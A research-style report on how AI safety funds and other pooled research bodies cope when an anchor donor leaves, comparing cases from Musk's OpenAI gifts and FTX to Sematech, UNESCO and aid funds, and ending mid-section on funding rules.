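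OpenAI replies that the gifts carried no restrictions and that its tax filings recorded none. It points out that Musk gave through intermediaries, which legally owned the money before passing it on, and that Musk now runs a competitor. Altman sent Musk the terms of the new company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk didn't object, and asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it. Musk answers that these messages hid how much was moving out of the nonprofit and how little the cap would limit profits.

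In the January ruling, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that Musk could sue as a donor even though his money had gone through intermediaries, and left the disputed facts for trial. If other courts follow this reasoning, a donor who attaches conditions to a gift may be able to enforce them years after leaving, even against an organisation that received the money indirectly.

In his suit against OpenAI, Elon Musk asked for $150 billion, payable to a charitable trust, and for the company to unwind its for-profit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. For Musk to win, the harm had to come after cutoff dates that fell between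 August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Because the jury decided the case on timing, it never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

Musk said he would appeal, but part of the original case is still open. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), written after 10 August, the judge had not yet issued the separate final judgment that Musk needed to appeal immediately. Antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending, and the judge had appointed a mediator to try to settle everything. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that Musk had announced an appeal. It also reported that a separate antitrust case by Musk's companies in Texas will go to trial on 15 March 2027.

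### Lost wealth and lost willingness

| | FTX Future Fund | OpenAI as a nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | $210M by September 2022 | $1B in 2015 |
| Paid | perhaps $100M | $133M by the end of 2020 |
| Warning | days | about three years |
| Why the money stopped | the donor's wealth collapsed | the largest known donor no longer agreed with the plan |
| Money already paid | the estate reclaimed some of it | Musk sued, too late |
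| What replaced it | part of other philanthropists' budgets | investors' money, on a much larger scale |

Bankman-Fried was willing to give, but his wealth collapsed, so the remaining donors could not keep his funding by negotiating with him or persuading him to stay. Musk had the money throughout, and the parties had months to bargain over control. They did not reach an agreement, and OpenAI went without the quarterly payments for more than a year before it announced the new company.

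The warning signs would also have been different. A grantee of the Future Fund could have learned something from FTX's accounts if they had been honest, but its dealings with the fund's staff gave no hint of trouble, whereas OpenAI's managers could see the disagreement in their own emails.

OpenAI could replace donors with investors because it expected to have something to sell. Anthropic also raised money from investors. A group that publishes safety research for anyone to use has no profits to share, so it has to find another donor or shrink. Investors eventually made OpenAI's nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, rich. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, nearly twice the total OpenAI received from donors in its first five years.

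## How do companies behave as donors, compared with governments?

OpenAI's corporate giving to safety research is separate from the OpenAI Foundation's. The company gives smaller sums, usually alongside its competitors. No AI company is known to have left a pooled safety fund, so the AI cases mainly show how companies join and whether they contribute again. Evidence about companies that leave or cut a pledge comes from older research bodies that worked on computer chips, air pollution and smoking.

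### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, announced the AI Safety Fund. Together with four philanthropic donors, they committed more than $10 million to independent researchers, mainly to develop tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. According to their joint announcement, published as OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), the companies saw the fund as an important part of keeping a promise they had made to the White House a few months earlier to help outsiders find flaws in their systems. They also expected more contributions, although one of the foundations hadn't yet formally committed its share, according to a footnote.

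The Frontier Model Forum's AI safety fund received little additional money. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* describes it as a $12 million fund. Twelve recipients shared $4 million in the first round, and eleven shared just over $5.2 million in November 2025, which would leave at most $2.8 million before running costs. The remainder may be smaller, because the executive director's letter in the same report puts the amount allocated at more than $10 million. According to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, Anthropic alone had operating expenses of more than $12 billion in 2025. That is more than a thousand times the size of the fund.

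The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran the AI Safety Fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum then took over and, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, will spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent bottlenecks. By November 2026 there was no sign of a third round.

None of the AI Safety Fund's donors has announced an exit, and none needed to, because they never promised a second payment. At the Green Climate Fund's replenishment conferences, every donor has to name a sum, so everyone can see who offers nothing. The AI Safety Fund has no such event, so it can run out of money without any company publicly deciding to stop giving.

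Meridian's closure also brought the fund closer to its donors. Experts from AI companies already sat on its advisory committee, but an outside organisation administered the money. The Forum's board consists of executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fund's rules had favoured the companies in one respect from the start. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, it would pay only for research on models that companies had already deployed. Outsiders can access those models, but the rule excludes testing before release, when the results could still change a company's decision.

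### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Its first backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. In February 2026 new partners added £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI supplied nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the £27 million total. The public announcements don't give the other companies' amounts or separate cash from computing credits.

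More than 800 teams applied and 60 won grants, averaging about £450,000. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that outsiders can do some useful work, especially on new concepts and theory, as well as AI companies can. It adds that OpenAI's money did not influence which projects the Institute chose, which is plausible because the Institute was already far into reviewing the applications. At the average grant size, OpenAI's contribution pays for about twelve projects that might otherwise have just missed out.

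The prospects for the second round are worrying. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a UK government press release from February 2026, promised that the round would open that summer. In March, the UK AI Security Institute still expected applications to reopen then, according to its web page *Our priority research areas*. By mid-August, its page *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely and gave no reason, though the Institute did expect to run other academic grant schemes.

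A general shortage of public money is an unlikely explanation, since CNA reports that the government announced another £120 million for the Institute in October. The Institute's staff may have had other priorities, or the partners may not have offered enough for a second round. Either way, researchers who spent the spring preparing an application lost the opportunity, although no donor had announced that it was leaving. A pool hosted by a government depends on the host's plans as well as its donors' money.

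### Credits instead of cash

In October 2026 the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, a nonprofit that will use AI to detect biological threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government will provide £100 million. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support, according to the government text reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

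The companies' gifts are in-kind contributions, meaning computing credits, staff time or model access instead of cash. They make up two thirds of the lab's £300 million headline total.

A credit buys only the donor's own product, so the lab can't use it to pay a biologist or rent a building. If the lab would have spent £30 million of its own cash on AI models, the first £30 million of credits is worth as much as cash, because it frees that much for other things. The remaining £170 million pays for computing the lab would not have bought, and is worth less to it than £170 million. How much less depends on whether the staff can find good uses for it.

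Credits also cost the donor less than their face value. A company normally counts them at the price it charges customers, which covers its profit and part of the cost of developing the model as well as the cost of running it. If running the model costs 40 pence for every pound charged, a gift of £100 million in credits costs the company £40 million. It costs even less if the computers would otherwise be idle. A company can therefore announce a much larger gift in credits than it would be willing to make in cash.

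When a cash donor leaves, the recipient keeps any unspent money, but unused credits lose their value if the donor stops honouring them or withdraws the model. OpenAI will give the lab access through a programme described in its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, which lets trusted partners use a specialised model called GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI decides which partners are trusted, and it could end the lab's access for security reasons even if it still wanted to support the lab's work. Having a second supplier gives the lab some protection, because Anthropic's models could take over some of the same tasks.

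There is still a good case for accepting credits. Researchers who study the most capable models need to use them heavily, and sometimes need a kind of access that companies don't sell. Credits also suit small projects. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for customising models. The grants only fund research on models whose parameters anyone can download, and Thinking Machines had just released two such models.

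### Sematech

Fourteen American chip companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed Sematech in 1987 because Japanese competitors were taking their customers. Sematech researched manufacturing methods that all its members could use. The Pentagon was expected to contribute $100 million a year for five years, and the members had to supply at least half of the annual budget. Each member paid at least $1 million a year, according to *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a review by GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress.

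Some of the companies' money came indirectly from the government. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) reports that five members had charged part of their dues to the government as overhead on other contracts, which the rules allowed. The members would still have covered their half even if the auditors had counted those amounts as government money.

LSI Logic and Micron left Sematech in 1992. By then, members got fewer benefits that their competitors couldn't also get. Sematech had originally planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in its own facility, but in 1991 about 48% went to outside work, mostly by makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, who sold to members and non-members alike. At first, members had the sole right to buy the improved equipment for a year, but in 1991 Sematech reduced this to a right to order it first. One industry analyst warned that Sematech would have a free-rider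 problem unless it gave members something non-members couldn't have.

The government took much longer to leave Sematech. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that, under the original agreement, the companies would take over all the funding once federal money ran out. But nobody had set criteria for when that should happen. In 1992 the Pentagon's research agency proposed giving Sematech $80 million the next year and then making it compete with other projects for money. Congressional committees recommended another $100 million anyway.

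In July 1994 Sematech's board voted to give up federal money. The Los Angeles Times' *Sematech May Begin Phasing Out $90 Million in Federal Funding* reported that the change could begin in about two years. The last federal payment, $50 million, came in the 1996 budget year, four years later than first planned. By then the government had contributed $848 million and Sematech's member companies $863 million, according to SEMATECH's final report to the Pentagon (1997).

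Military & Aerospace Electronics' *193-nanometer lithography next challenge for Sematech* instead describes the exit as Congress's decision to withdraw support because Sematech had achieved its purpose. The 1994 newspaper report supports Sematech's version. But the board may have been making the best of things, since it had known for two years that the Pentagon wanted to stop funding Sematech.

After government funding ended, Sematech's budget fell from $200 million a year to about $150 million, all of it from ten members. The average member's payment rose from about $7 million to $15 million, and the increase replaced roughly half of the government's old share. With only companies paying, the research also became less of a public good. Sematech's stated mission changed from keeping the United States first in the world semiconductor market in 1993 to "create shared competitive advantage"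 for members in 1996. According to the final report, benefits to outsiders, which Sematech had never objected to, could no longer be the emphasis.

Members seem to have valued Sematech partly as a way to save money. A study by Irwin and Klenow, described in the National Academies' *Securing the Future* (2003), found that members spent slightly less of their sales revenue on their own research than they otherwise would have. The effect was small and only marginally significant, but it suggests that companies used the pool more to avoid paying separately for the same work than to fund work that none of them would have done alone.

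### Car makers and a tobacco company

The Health Effects Institute studies how air pollution harms people. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry set it up in 1980 and each pay about half of its core budget. The industry had a practical reason to take part, because American law required car makers to show that new emission controls didn't create unreasonable health risks, and they wanted evidence their regulator would accept. A scientific committee, not the funders, selects the studies, and a separate committee reviews the results.

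In 2000 the institute published its reanalysis of two large studies that had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. Industry groups had attacked the studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed them. The car makers kept paying, even though the result strengthened the case for stricter rules. The even split between government and car maker funding helps explain why people on both sides trust the institute, but it also means that losing the government would remove about half of the core budget, far more than losing a single car maker would.

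The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World had only one donor, Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro cigarettes outside the United States. In 2017 the company pledged about $80 million a year for twelve years, or $960 million in total. The World Health Organization urged governments not to work with the foundation, and the heads of many public health schools refused its money.

In 2020 Philip Morris cut the pledge in steps, down to $35 million a year starting in 2022, which was 56% less than it had first promised. In 2023 the two sides ended their agreement with about six years left on the pledge. Philip Morris made a final payment of $122.5 million, equal to three and a half years at the reduced rate. The foundation then stopped accepting tobacco money and changed its name.

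A second donor might have protected the foundation, but Philip Morris's money put other donors off. An AI safety fund with one company as its anchor donor could have a milder version of this problem, because some funders in the field, such as Astralis, already avoid AI companies' money.

### Governments that fund a single organisation

BetaKit reports that in September 2026 Canada and Germany gave C$300 million to LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory in Montreal. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, started the laboratory in 2025 to build "Scientist AI", a system meant to monitor and restrain other AI systems. The grant is about six times the size of the Alignment Project, which had also chosen LawZero as one of its 60 grantees.

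Both governments could have paid into a pool instead, but they would have had less say over where the work happened. LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up computing infrastructure in Canada. The Canadian AI minister described the investment as strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity". Private benefits like these, which Olson and Zeckhauser also saw in NATO, help explain why a single laboratory raised so much more than a fund that supports researchers in eight countries.

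LawZero chose to be a nonprofit partly to protect itself from market and government pressure. It now depends on two governments for a great deal of money. Having two helps because they hold elections at different times, but each has its own reasons for supporting LawZero, and a new German government might care less about a laboratory based in Montreal.

### Where the two kinds of donor differ

The last column of this table shows how many funds and research bodies support each comparison, with company cases first and government cases second. Some cases appear in both counts.

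| | Companies | Governments | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main motive | Rules, reputation or savings for the business | Security, public trust or jobs at home | 4 and 3 |
| Form of the promise | One-off gift, yearly dues or signed pledge | Signed agreement that still needs budget approval | 3 and 3 |
| Who can cancel | The company's managers | Ministers, the legislature or both | 2 and 3 |
| Warning | Little evidence | From almost none to about two years | 1 and 3 |
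| Usual conditions | What researchers may study | How and where they spend the money | 3 and 3 |
| Conflict of interest | Research may harm the donor's sales | Donor may want evidence for its own policy | 3 and 1 |
| Main exposure | Profits and share prices | Elections and spending cuts | 0 and 2 |

Each comparison rests on at most four cases of either kind of donor, and some on one or none. The best-supported difference is in who can cancel funding. Philip Morris could cut its pledge without a legislative vote. A government usually has at least two bodies that can stop a payment, but one can also keep funding going when the other wants to end it. Congress's approvals kept American money for Gavi available until the administration agreed to release it. Sematech received federal money for years after the Pentagon's research agency had proposed ending its special grant. A company that changes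 its mind rarely has a second decision-maker who can keep the money coming.

The legal form of a promise seems to matter less than whether the recipient can risk enforcing it. The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World had a signed pledge, but suing Philip Morris would have meant suing its only source of income. Governments give themselves more legal freedom to withdraw. Under the law on Sematech in the U.S. Code's *Cooperative Research Program*, the Pentagon's memorandum with the companies did not count as a contract under federal purchasing rules. The same law authorised $100 million for 1988 from that year's defence budget, and later payments depended on later budgets.

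The evidence is too thin to say whether companies or governments give more warning before cutting funds. Sematech knew about two years ahead that its federal money would end, while the Green Climate Fund had no comparable notice of the American cancellation in 2025. Philip Morris agreed its cuts in 2020, about two years before payments reached their lowest annual level. Public records don't clearly show when managers first told recipients about the other company cuts in this section.

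Governments set more conditions than companies do on how grants are managed. Under the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding SEMATECH*, federal auditors could inspect the consortium's records directly. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, is giving two new AI laboratories about £8 million each at first and will release the rest after an assessment in autumn 2026. Staging the money limits the government's loss if a laboratory does poorly, but the laboratory can't safely make long-term hires until it passes. Companies more often restrict the research topic, as the AI Safety Fund did with its rule about deployed models.

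Conflicts of interest are easier to see in companies, because the research can directly threaten their sales, but governments have them too. The British government wants AI to be both safe and more widely used. AI minister Kanishka Narayan defended the Alignment Project partly on the grounds that a lack of trust was holding back adoption. Staff also move between companies and government. Matt Clifford, who praised the biosecurity lab on Anthropic's behalf, had previously been the Prime Minister's AI adviser, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026). There is no evidence that this affected the lab, but such overlap makes it harder to treat company and government backing as two independent opinions of a project.

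None of the company cuts described here clearly resulted from falling profits. The evidence that market downturns reduce giving comes mostly from individual donors, such as Sam Bankman-Fried and the Long-Term Future Fund's supporters who cut back when technology shares fell. A downturn is still a serious risk for AI safety funding, because the AI Safety Fund's four companies and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth all depend on the same industry, so a slump could weaken several donors at once. Governments hold elections at different times, which makes their cuts less likely to coincide, although Britain, Germany and Canada all reduced their Global Fund pledges in the same round as the United States.

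Companies probably look more reliable in the record than they are, because a government's missing payment shows up in published accounts, while usually nothing records that a company has stopped giving after one donation.

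## When a large donor leaves, do the others make up the loss?

The best-documented exits have had very different results. In 2019, the Green Climate Fund's other donors roughly made up for the loss of US funding. When the United States cut its Global Fund pledge in 2025, other governments cut theirs too, so the fund lost far more than the US cut alone.

### Measuring replacement

The replacement rate is the extra money other donors give because of an exit, divided by the money the departed donor would have given. Nobody can observe either amount directly, because both depend on what would have happened if the donor had stayed.

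Suppose a fund receives $100 million a year, with $40 million from its anchor donor and $60 million from everyone else. The anchor leaves, and a year later the others give $72 million. They seem to have replaced $12 million of the $40 million, or 30%. But if their giving was already growing by 10% a year, they would have given $66 million anyway, so they replaced $6 million, or 15%. If a recession would otherwise have cut their giving to $54 million, they replaced $18 million, or 45%.

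Recessions make replacement hard to measure because they often hit several donors at once. A fall in share prices can drive out the anchor donor and also shrink everyone else's gifts. The replacement rate then looks negative, even if the others are giving more than they would have without the exit. The Long-Term Future Fund's smaller donors had cut their giving by about 80% before Open Philanthropy began to step back, so a simple before-and-after comparison would count that earlier loss as an effect of the exit.

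A partial remedy is to compare the fund with a period or a similar fund in which no large donor left. For the Green Climate Fund in 2019, subtracting the growth in the next round, when the United States was paying again, lowers the replacement rate at constant exchange rates from 125% to 93%.

The replacement rate also depends on the period measured. If other donors replace nothing in the first year, half the loss in the second and all of it in the third, the rate is 100% in the third year but 50% over all three. A laboratory that closed in the first year probably won't reopen. For a fund that holds a replenishment every four years, a one-year rate is weak evidence of donors' intentions.

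Finally, a fund can recover by drawing money away from other work in its field. If a foundation replaces a fund's lost $5 million by cancelling $5 million of its own safety grants, the fund's replacement rate is 100% and the field's is zero.

### When government money changes, do private donors respond?

Most of the statistical evidence is on the reverse question of whether people give less when a government gives more. *Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combined the results of earlier studies. Each extra dollar of government support went with 64 cents less in private gifts in experiments, and 6 cents more in other kinds of data.

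If donors respond to cuts as they do to increases, the experiments imply that they would replace 64% of the lost money. The other data imply that private donors would instead give slightly less.

The experimental average is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 58 to 70 cents in de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking's *Crowding-out or crowding-in*. But laboratory players usually have few fellow donors, and the experimenter tells them exactly how much the "government" has taken from them to give to the cause. Real donors know very little about how much public money a charity receives, so they can hardly react when that amount changes.

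Field data can hide crowding out because an event such as an earthquake leads both governments and households to give more. The average is small, but the estimates vary widely, with about two thirds of all the estimates negative and a third positive. Studies of grants to particular organisations were less likely to find crowding out than studies of direct government spending. A pooled fund is more like an organisation that receives grants, which suggests that the other donors would replace little of the loss.

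Whether other donors make up the loss also depends largely on whether the organisation asks them for money. Andreoni and Payne, in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, followed more than 8,000 charities and found that government grants reduced private gifts by about 72% of the grants' value. Most of this reduction occurred because charities put less effort into fundraising after receiving a grant. Donors who gave less of their own accord accounted for at most 30% of it.

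If that works in reverse, a charity that loses a $1 million grant could get back about $720,000, but at least $500,000 of that would have to come from its own fundraising. De Wit and colleagues cite studies in which American and Canadian charities put more effort into fundraising after government cuts, while German ones found it increasingly difficult to find income. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had neglected fundraising, looked more like the German charities.

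These results apply to households better than to foundations. A household may see a government grant as funded by its own taxes, but a foundation has usually paid little or none of that tax. The reactions that matter most in AI safety are those among foundations, businesses and households, and De Wit and colleagues note that research on these is rare.

### Government donors tend to move together

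Studies of foreign aid directly examine how large donors respond to one another. The evidence mostly suggests that governments give more to a country when others give more, so they would not replace a donor that left. If they were free-riding, they would give less when others gave more, and would partly replace the lost donor.

Davies and Klasen (2019), in *Darlings and Orphans*, studied aid from 21 governments to 51 countries between 1988 and 2013. When all other donors raised their aid to a country by 1%, each donor raised its own by 0.458%, almost entirely in the same year. If the same relationship holds for cuts, a government would reduce its aid by about 4.6% when other donors cut theirs by 10%. They call this herding, and suggest that governments unsure about a recipient treat other governments' gifts as information.

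Donors could also raise or cut their giving together because they share interests. A 2006 study by Mascarenhas and Sandler likewise found that governments mostly treat others' giving as a complement to their own. But in *Of Donor Coordination, Free-Riding, Darlings, and Orphans*, Davies and Klasen (2013) object that the study did not control for the usual reasons for giving aid, so it can't show whether donors were responding to each other or acting on shared motives. Their own study controls for many of these reasons, but it can't control for all of them.

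The two versions differ on some details. The 2013 version, which used data up to 2007, put the effect at about 0.3% and found it only in countries that donors neglected. In the 2019 version, the effect came mainly from countries that donors favoured. The positive effect itself is more reliable, since both versions found it. The 2013 version also found that governments particularly followed the five largest donors, which is a bad sign for a fund that loses its main donor.

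Money paid through international bodies may be steadier. Frot and Santiso's *Herding in Aid Allocation* found that individual governments always herded, while multilateral donors did so little or not at all. But the multilateral donors were choosing which countries to support with money they already had, and governments still decide how much to pay into them.

### What happens to international bodies after an American exit

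In *Multilateralismus ohne Amerika?*, Heinkelmann-Wild (2025) examined 110 cases since the Second World War in which the United States abandoned an international organisation or treaty.

| After the United States left | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries' support stayed stable | 32 | 29% |
| The institution survived but decayed | 62 | 56% |
| The institution failed | 16 | 15% |

These figures don't measure how often other donors replace lost funding, because many of the institutions were treaties with no budget. One was the Open Skies agreement on surveillance flights, which failed after Russia followed the United States out. The results do suggest that institutions usually survive a member's exit, but that they survive undamaged much less often.

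An organization can survive a funding cut even if other donors don't make up the loss. Reinsberg and Gatti (2025), in *Don't panic, history shows development orgs can survive budget cuts*, point out that past cuts did not cripple the World Health Organization. But they thought other donors were unlikely to offset the latest American withdrawal, which could cost the organization a fifth of its budget.

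Past cases may also overstate how much other donors would make up now. *Second Attempt at America First* (Dijkstra, 2026) describes the second Trump administration's attack on international bodies as much wider and faster than the first administration's. Heinkelmann-Wild said in an LMU interview, *As US disengagement puts global institutions to the test* (2025), that European governments were also doing less to fill the gaps this time. The interview attributes this to the rise of right-wing populism, the after-effects of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, which has moved money into defence.

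Aid budgets fit that account. American aid fell by $38 billion between 2023 and 2025, and German aid fell by $12 billion, according to Devpolicy Blog's *The confederacy of cutters*. The article projects that the American cut will reach about $47 billion by 2028, while Spain and Italy together add about $3 billion. Even if Spain and Italy were responding only to the American cuts, their increases would replace about 6% of the loss.

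The United States did not cause all the other cuts. Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Canada had announced reductions during 2024, before President Trump returned to office, according to Devpolicy Blog's *Burden-shedding* (2025). Among recipients, the Center for Global Development found that few African governments raised new revenue or moved spending to compensate for the 2025 cuts.

### UNESCO after 2011

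The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, several times. It gave a year's notice in 1983 and stayed away until 2003. In 2011 it remained a member but stopped paying after UNESCO admitted Palestine. The executive board had recommended admission on 5 October, and the full membership approved it on 31 October by 107 votes to 14. Members could have foreseen the loss of funding when they voted, because two American laws from the 1990s required the United States to stop paying.

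The United States had been paying 22% of UNESCO's regular budget, which is funded by assessed contributions. It withheld a $65 million payment due in November 2011, and UNESCO suspended some activities and started no new projects for the rest of the year, according to Devex's *UNESCO struggles to address major funding shortfall* (2011). UNESCO then cut its 2012–2013 budget from $653 million to $465 million. It reduced staff travel costs by 73% and consultant costs by 70%, and abolished more than 40 posts.

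UNESCO also opened an emergency fund, which had received $75.1 million by late 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Educational, Scientific, and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)*. This sum gives three different replacement rates:

| Compared with | Loss | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid American dues for 2011–2013 | about $237M | 32% |
| The cut in the 2012–2013 budget | $188M | 40% |
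| Unpaid American dues for 2012–2013 only | about $158M | 48% |

All three could be too high, because some donors may have given the emergency fund money that they would otherwise have given to UNESCO in another form. UNESCO's director-general, Irina Bokova, said the fund was not a long-term solution.

Other members then held back money for their own reasons. Japan, the second-largest contributor, repeatedly withheld payments starting in 2015. According to RPTU's *Quo vadis UNESCO?*, by November 2017 UNESCO was missing almost a third of its budget and members owed it more than $640 million.

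UNESCO did better in the long run. The United States rejoined in 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026. When it made the announcement, it supplied only 8% of the budget, and private contributions had doubled since 2018, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025). UNESCO's head at the time, Audrey Azoulay, said the organisation had offset the falling American share.

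However, the drop from 22% to 8% overstates the change because the 22% was a share of the assessed budget, whereas the 8% is a share of the overall budget, which includes voluntary gifts. UNESCO did become less dependent on the United States, but this took more than a decade and relied partly on donors who can stop giving at any time.

### The UN Population Fund and ITER

The UN Population Fund pays for family planning and maternal health care. Since the 1980s, Republican presidents have repeatedly cut off US funding, accusing the fund of supporting coercive population policies, and Democratic presidents have restored the money. George W. Bush's government refused to pay the $34 million that Congress offered each year. By 2005 it had withheld more than $125 million, while every African nation pledged money that year, according to Global Policy Forum's *Financing of UN Programmes, Funds and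 Specialized Agencies*. The number of donors doesn't measure how much of the lost money they replaced.

Heinkelmann-Wild reports that other member countries gave more to the UN Population Fund after President Trump ended American contributions in 2017. At the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, other countries instead followed the United States in cutting contributions, and the agency had to reduce services sharply. Both agencies were politically contentious, so controversy alone doesn't explain the difference. The Population Fund's donors had seen the United States leave and return before, so they may have expected the gap to be temporary.

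ITER is an experimental reactor meant to show that nuclear fusion can produce more heat than it consumes. The European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States designed it together, and by 1998 they had a design that would cost about $6 billion. Congress then ended American participation. The remaining three produced a smaller design in 2001, with a third of the fusion power at about half the cost.

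When the United States left the ITER fusion project, the remaining partners didn't need to replace its share because they redesigned the reactor to cost $3 billion instead of $6 billion. With equal shares, each of the three would pay $1 billion, compared with $1.5 billion each for four partners under the original design. The exit was only part of the reason for the redesign, since the other governments had also balked at the original price. The United States rejoined in 2003, when China and South Korea also entered the project, which is now under construction in France. Partners can rescue a project this way only if a smaller version still answers the scientific question.

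### The cases compared

The shares in this table are calculated from different totals, such as pledges, gifts or budgets. "Replacement" means money the same organisation received from other sources. "Within three years" includes cases with less than three years of records.

| Organisation, donor and year | Donor's share | Warning | Replaced within one year | Replaced within three years | Result |
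|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Climate Fund, US, 2017 | 29% | Little | None | 85–125% of the pledge | Kept its size |
| Green Climate Fund, US, 2025 | About 22% | Little | None | Too soon | Approvals rose, future money fell |
| Green Climate Fund, UK cut, 2026 | About 19% | About three months | Too soon | Too soon | Shrinking |
| Global Fund, US cut, 2025 | About 36% | Little | None, and others cut too | Too soon | Shrank |
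| Gavi, US, 2025 | Third-largest donor | About six months | Unknown | Too soon | Shrank its plans |
| CEPI, US, 2025 | About 6% | Unclear | Unknown | Too soon | Narrowed, partly for other reasons |
| UNESCO, US, 2011 | 22% | About four weeks | Unknown | 32–48% after two years | Shrank |
| UN Population Fund, US, 2017 | Unknown | Unknown | Others gave more, amount unknown | Unknown | Survived |
| ITER, US, late 1990s | One of four partners | Unclear | None known | None known | Changed to a cheaper design |
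| Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy, 2023 | 40% | Planned, with a six-month match | About 20% at most | Closed | Shrank, then closed for other reasons |
| EA Infrastructure Fund, Open Philanthropy, 2023 | 84% | Same | Unknown | Unknown | Still open |
| FTX Future Fund, FTX, 2022 | All or nearly all | Days | None | None | Closed |
| OpenAI's nonprofit, Musk, 2017 | 29% | Months | None known | More than all, from investors | Changed into a company with investors |
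| Sematech, US government, 1996 | About half | About two years | Unknown | About half, timing unclear | Shrank and changed its purpose |
| Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, Philip Morris, 2020–2023 | All | About two years for the first cuts | None known | None known | Changed its name and funding |

Smaller donors to the Long-Term Future Fund gave roughly $1 million more than expected, about 20% of the $4.8 million or so that Open Philanthropy supplied in 2022. Some of that $1 million was probably money they would otherwise have given later.

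Few organizations in the table fully replaced the money they lost, and only the Green Climate Fund did so through other donors. Its other government donors were not going through the same political change as the United States, and they could respond at a pledging conference two years later. Other countries also raised their giving to the UN Population Fund after an exit that many of them opposed. This fits Heinkelmann-Wild's *After Exit*, which finds that abandoned institutions held up when other Western governments and the institutions' own staff took the lead. OpenAI raised much more money than it had lost, but only by offering investors a return.

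Where the remaining donors made up little of the loss, they often had problems of their own. Several governments were cutting aid when the United States reduced its Global Fund pledge, and the Long-Term Future Fund's donors had lost money on technology shares and cryptocurrency. No organisation that got half or more of its money from one donor is known to have replaced all of it. That fits the economic model, in which the replacement rate falls as the departing donor's share of the wealth grows. But UNESCO also failed to make up its loss, though the departing donor had provided only a modest share of its money.

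Funds that had longer warning did not reliably replace more of the lost money. The Long-Term Future Fund shrank despite a planned exit and a generous match, while the Green Climate Fund had little warning in 2017 and kept its size. Longer warning may still help a fund choose its cuts carefully, which a replacement rate doesn't measure.

Fifteen rows are too few to settle any of this, and they aren't all independent. Four describe decisions by one American administration in 2025, and two describe a single decision by Open Philanthropy. Only three concern organisations that paid for AI safety work, and other philanthropists didn't replace the full loss in any of them.

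The table also over-represents organisations that lasted long enough to publish accounts. Even the FTX Future Fund left no final account. Suppose ten funds lose their anchor donors, and five of them replace none of their losses and close within a year without reporting anything. If the other five replace 40% of their losses on average, a study of published records would find an average of 40%, although the average for all ten is 20%.

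The results above from Heinkelmann-Wild's larger dataset are similarly uncertain, because they cover only 110 of its more than 160 American exits. If the other 50 or so institutions all failed, the failure rate would be about 41% instead of 15%, and if none did, it would be about 10%. Among small funds, the bias could also be in the opposite direction, because a fund has little reason to announce a donor's exit if its other donors quietly covered the loss.

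## Which funding rules reduce the damage?

When an anchor donor leaves, other donors rarely replace all of the lost money, so a fund needs rules that help even when nobody steps in. The fund has to adopt most of these rules before the donor leaves, and each one has drawbacks while everyone is still contributing.

Suppose a fund grants $10 million a year. Its anchor donor gives $4 million and six smaller donors give $1 million each. The anchor announces it is leaving, and the others keep giving the same amount unless a rule changes what they owe. The table shows what the fund could then grant, in millions of dollars.

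| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Fixed formula that bills the others for the missing share | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Binding pledge with two years left | 10 | 10 | 6 | 26 |
| Tapered exit, with payments of 3, 2 and 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 24 |
| One year's notice at full pay | 10 | 6 | 6 | 22 |
| Reserve of 4 | 8.7 | 7.3 | 6 | 22 |
| Cap of one third on any donor's share | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
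| Round that starts only if donors commit 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Formulas and caps

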